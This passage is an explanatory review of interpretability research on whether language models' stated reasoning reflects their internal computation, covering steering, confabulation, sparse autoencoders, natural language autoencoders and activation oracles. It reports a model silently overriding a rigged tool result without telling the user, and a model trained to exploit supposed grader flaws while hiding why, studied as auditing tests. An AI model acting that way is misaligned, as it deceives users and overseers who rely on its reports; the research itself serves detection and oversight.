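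They also tested how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models. In the second column, guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Chance that a later "yes" scored above a later "no" | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed after misleading reasoning |
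|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 99–100% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 81–96% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 69–88% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms and social judgements, the answer was almost completely predictable before the reasoning began. It was least predictable for logical deduction, where writing out the steps raised the accuracy of three of the five models by at least 10 percentage points. The larger Gemma model improved from 65% to 90% on that task, but hardly at all on anachronisms. But misleading reasoning changed most of the answers about anachronisms, so an early answer can still change during the reasoning.

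To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activity at every token the model wrote, a technique called steering. They took questions the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong steering in a random direction. Random steering also reversed some answers, because a model that can no longer reason will guess, and a guess reverses a yes-or-no answer half the time.

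The reasoning the models wrote before a wrong answer is more revealing. One model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. To check the consistency of its grades, the researchers randomly sampled 200 cases from all the models, tasks and steering strengths. The original grades for those cases were as follows.

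| | New answer follows from the stated premises | New answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |

About three-quarters of the 200 cases contained a false premise, but only 47 (24%) contained one that supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for those 47, which adds another definition to the existing ones. When GPT-5-mini graded the cases again, it put 41 in that group. The five cases it considered sound must be grading errors, because all the final answers were wrong. More than half of the cases were incoherent, and incoherence became more common with stronger steering.

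Steering can make a model invent support for an answer, but it usually made the reasoning worse in a less organised way. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so some answers may have changed because of that alone and not because of the reasoning. The 40 cases with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow would fit that explanation.

Most of the published examples concern particular people or objects, like the claim about Messi, but one involves a general claim. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally answered that "telling on people" was not appropriate. After mild steering towards "yes", it wrote that telling on people, "also known as whistleblowing", is generally seen as commendable because it protects others. This claim serves as the reason for the verdict, and it would mislead a reader about new cases, such as a child who reports a classmate for chewing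 gum.

That sentence comes closest in these studies to an invented principle with a known cause, because the researchers had pushed the model towards the answer the principle supports. But people do praise whistleblowers, so the model may have exaggerated a common opinion rather than invented a new one. Cox and colleagues did not count how many of the false premises were general, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the example is typical.

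The results may not apply to reasoning models. Cox and colleagues repeated the work on one, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering reversed them barely more often than random pushes did. They suspect that such models do more of their reasoning in the text they write. Jeripity Venkata's results weakly support this. When three reasoning models reversed an answer, their private reasoning changed more than the explanation they gave the user, but there were only 23 reversals, and Gemini accounted for most of the difference.

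### Concepts in meaningless input

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when the input contains nothing to interpret. In their first experiment, they gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, an image model with the same basic design as a language model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to Anthropic's, to find features in CLIP's activity.

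To see what the features represented, the researchers showed the model 50,000 ordinary photographs. Many of the features responded most strongly to photographs of one kind of thing. Some could also change the model's output. When the researchers added one of these features to the model's activity for 32 unrelated pictures, the model gave all 32 the label that matched the feature. So noise had activated parts of the model that represent real objects.

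Suresh and colleagues found a related effect in a small language model, Pythia-160m. Shuffling the words of a text increased the number of active features, by an average of 81 in the most affected layer. Shuffling longer chunks, which preserved more of the meaning, had less effect. They conclude that models impose more structure as the input becomes less meaningful. A more mundane explanation is that the autoencoder had learned its features from ordinary text, so it needed more of them to describe activity that ordinary text doesn't produce.

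The noise experiment shows that a model can activate a concept with no evidence for it. The features in the experiment stood for kinds of object, and a concept such as "dog" makes no claim that could be true or false. The finding is therefore not about a single fact or a general principle, although the word "narrative" in the title could suggest that the models were building theories.

In the last experiment, which dealt with actual errors, Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles, and another program scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article did not support. The researchers could predict whether a summary would score above or below the median 73% of the time, using only the features that the article had activated before Gemma wrote anything. They then switched off the ten features, out of 16,384, most closely associated with high scores. Among the quarter of summaries that had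 scored worst, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

That is a real improvement from a very small change, although 0.72 is still a bad score. The program also combines every kind of unsupported content into one score. A summary could score high because it gives the wrong name for a hospital, or because it turns a result in adults under 50 into a rule about all adults. It is therefore unclear from the lower average which of these errors became less common.

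## Whether a trace could show a framework being built

Suppose a model states rule B, the false digit test for 7, almost every time someone asks whether 91 is divisible by 7, and researchers can record and change everything that happens inside it. They would want to know where the rule first appears, what the model built it from, and whether it forms before or after the model reaches the answer "no". They would also want to know whether the same internal structure produces the model's answers about other numbers, and whether removing that structure removes those answers.

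| Question | Evidence that the model built rule B and uses it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the rule first appear? | The model's activity links digit sums with divisibility by 7 before it writes anything about digits | The link appears only after the model has written "digits sum" |
| Does it come before the answer? | The model adds 9 and 1, and changing the resulting 10 to 14 turns "no" into "yes" | The model settles on "no" without adding, and pushing it towards "yes" makes it write a different rule |
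| What is it made from? | Features for the true rule for 9 are active early, and suppressing them stops the model from stating rule B | Suppressing them makes no difference |
| Does the same structure drive new answers? | Asked about 16 in a new conversation, the model adds 1 and 6, gets 7 and answers "yes" | The model rejects 16, or accepts it for another reason |
| Does removing the structure remove those answers? | Cutting the link between digit sums and 7 makes the model reject 16, 25 and 34 | The model still accepts them |

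The results could easily be mixed. A model might settle on "no", adapt the rule for 9 to justify it, and never use the adapted rule again.

The number 16 is more informative than 91 for the removal test, as it is for the test on new cases. If a model rejects 91 both for its digit sum and for looking prime, it could still answer "no" after researchers removed either cause. The model probably also uses the digit-sum features for the true rules for 3 and 9, so researchers would have to check that the altered model still accepts 27 as a multiple of 9. If it didn't, they might only have damaged its arithmetic.

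Once the model has written "as with 3 and 9", those words would activate features for the rule for 9 regardless of where rule B came from. The features are evidence of rule B's origin only if they were active before the model wrote that phrase.

Researchers should first ask the model about 16 in several fresh conversations. This takes almost no effort, and they can trace a "yes" only if the model gives one.

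### Why a framework is harder to trace than a fact

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token on one prompt. Even a short statement of rule B takes more than twenty tokens, and an explanation with examples may take two hundred. Researchers would need a graph for each important token and would then have to show that all the graphs involve the same idea. Allan Brooks's theory that numbers emerge over time developed across more than a million words, far more than anyone could trace this way.

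Part of a framework's structure is also in the text. After the model has written rule B, it can read the rule. If the user then asks about 16, the model may answer "yes" based on the written rule alone. Researchers could test this by editing the rule so that the digits must sum to a multiple of 8. A model that relies on the text should then reject 16 and accept 17. Attribution graphs are weak here, since they don't explain why a model attends to one earlier word and not another.

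A rule that a model improvises once may have no lasting internal form. Conversations don't normally change a model's weights, so stating rule B leaves no trace in them. The weights do hold whatever made the rule likely, such as knowledge of the rule for 9 and a tendency to give reasons. A list of features learned from ordinary text will probably have no entry for rule B, and its absence would be weak evidence that the model had not represented it.

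### Putting internal activity into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of tool that turns a model's activity at one token into a few short paragraphs of English, without depending on a fixed list of features. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activity as a long list of numbers and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the original numbers from it.

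Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. Later training rewards the pair for reproducing the numbers closely, but does not directly reward a description for being true. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activity and 1 means a perfect copy, Anthropic's tools scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the later training.

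Researchers can test a description by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words. They then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house". With rule B, researchers could change "digit sum" to "last digit" in a description and see whether the model then stated a rule about last digits.

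The tool has also given evidence about whether an answer came first. The researchers had Opus 4.6 run a calculation with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model told the user 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the code tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Descriptions and an attribution graph could also help show whether "no" came before rule B.

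The most relevant test involved a model with a false general belief. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional academic paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which are automatic graders used in post-training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. AI agents then investigated the model. Agents with the new tool could discover that the model represented its behavior as exploiting supposed flaws in its graders, even when they had no access to its training data. A tool based on features revealed the habit of adding chocolate but not the general idea behind it.

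This is encouraging, because the descriptions connected particular acts to a general falsehood. But the model had learned that falsehood from many documents rather than improvising it. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the same model, so it may have known about the fictional paper from its own training rather than from the activity it was describing. The problem would be worse with rule B, because any verbalizer made from a capable language model knows the rules for 3 and 9 and could give a plausible account of how rule B was derived from them.

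### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool's claims about the text the model was reading, since anyone can compare those claims with the text. They found false claims at a "substantial rate", and that rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than one-off claims.

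Other researchers have found high error rates in tools for open models. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about 90% of the specific details in one tool's descriptions were false. For example, a description might contain "James is alive" where the text had "Mike is alive". The reconstructor relied heavily on these false details. The wrong name may still indicate that the text mentions a man by his first name, which would help to reproduce the numbers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits 1,517 claims from a tool for Qwen 2.5 7B and focuses on the same problem of false statements whose wording helps the reconstruction.

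*How robust are natural language autoencoders* ran a more drastic experiment, starting a tool on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses. After training, the tool reproduced the numbers nearly as well as an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two halves of the tool can therefore work together using descriptions that are almost all implausible, so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true. More training may not help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

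None of these checks can verify a statement about the model's reasoning. For example, nobody can tell from the prompt whether the model is adapting the rule for 9. If the descriptions mention digit sums at ten tokens in a row, the theme is probably real, but a single sentence about where the rule came from deserves much less trust.

The tools are improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used activity from several layers (stages of the computation) and positions (places in the text). They also adapted the method to long transcripts and reduced the number of false claims. One of their tests measures whether the tool can catch a model silently making something up, which is close to what catching rule B would require. Scores on some of their tests fell, though, when training went on too long.

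Researchers can also train language models to answer questions about a model's activity, such as whether the model is hiding something, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. This method is convenient, but the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether rule B came from the rule for 9 might answer yes because that is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' test scores by up to 10%.

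Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the remaining problems. An oracle may also work out what the text said and answer from that, which makes it hard to measure how well it can read anything else. Their changes made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers come with no indication of confidence.

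Anthropic used its description tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

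A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a false alarm may only require a second look, but an account of how rule B arose has to be right about causes. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers will have less written reasoning to compare the tools' descriptions with.

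### Convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, to show how easily this could produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks whose internal numbers are random.

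The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network. If *k* of *N* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1). With 100 copies, the p-value is about 0.01 if none scores that well and about 0.05 if four do.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using classifiers that read its internal activity. Classifiers trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones beat guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input words.

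The same could happen with rule B. A classifier might find the digit sum of 91 in a model's activity just because the digits 9 and 1 are in the prompt. To show that training had taught the model to compute the sum, researchers would need to find the sum more reliably in the trained model than in random copies of it. They would also have to show that the model used the sum.

Random copies can expose an explanation that would fit anything, but they don't help to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or about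 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 matches, covering both algorithms, that passed every intervention test. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one. Wider networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, up to about four tasks. A language model has billions of internal numbers and performs a vast number of tasks, so it is hard to guess which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have this problem, but think that anyone who believes they don't should show why.

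### What better interventions can settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which interventions do not identify the right explanation. Two parts of a system, P and Q, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the system outputs 1 if either part holds a 1. If researchers switch off Q, P still produces the right output, so they might conclude that P is responsible. Switching off P instead would make Q look responsible, and neither explanation is simpler than the other.

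Researchers can settle which explanation is right by forcing a part to hold a 1 while the input is 0. Forcing P to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that Q alone produces the output. Forcing Q to 1 rules out the opposite explanation in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both parts fits the results.

For rule B, P might be the digit sum of 91 and Q the impression that 91 is prime, with "no" as the output. Switching off either one would leave the output at "no". Changing only the digit sum, to 14, would be more informative, though a strong impression that 91 is prime could still keep the output at "no". Repeating the change on numbers that don't look prime, such as 92, would help separate the two causes.

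An extra intervention can rule out explanations that fit the earlier results exactly, but it can never add new ones. It is hard to know which interventions to try. The researchers knew about both parts of the small example beforehand, but in a large model they may not know that a second cause exists. The 159 matches in Méloux and colleagues' network remained after every intervention the method called for. When several explanations remain, the paper on dead salmons recommends reporting all of them.

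The remaining ambiguity may not matter to a developer who wants to fix the error. Two explanations of rule B might both predict that the model will accept 16 and show how to prevent it, so the developer could use either one. But the explanations might differ on whether the model extended the rule for 9 or worked backwards from "no", which is what someone asking how the framework was built wants to know.

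Conversations in which the same model gives a correct test for 7 would be a stricter control than a random network, because they would involve the same knowledge of digits and of the rule for 9. If the supposed origin of rule B appeared just as strongly in those conversations, it could not by itself explain why the model stated a false rule.
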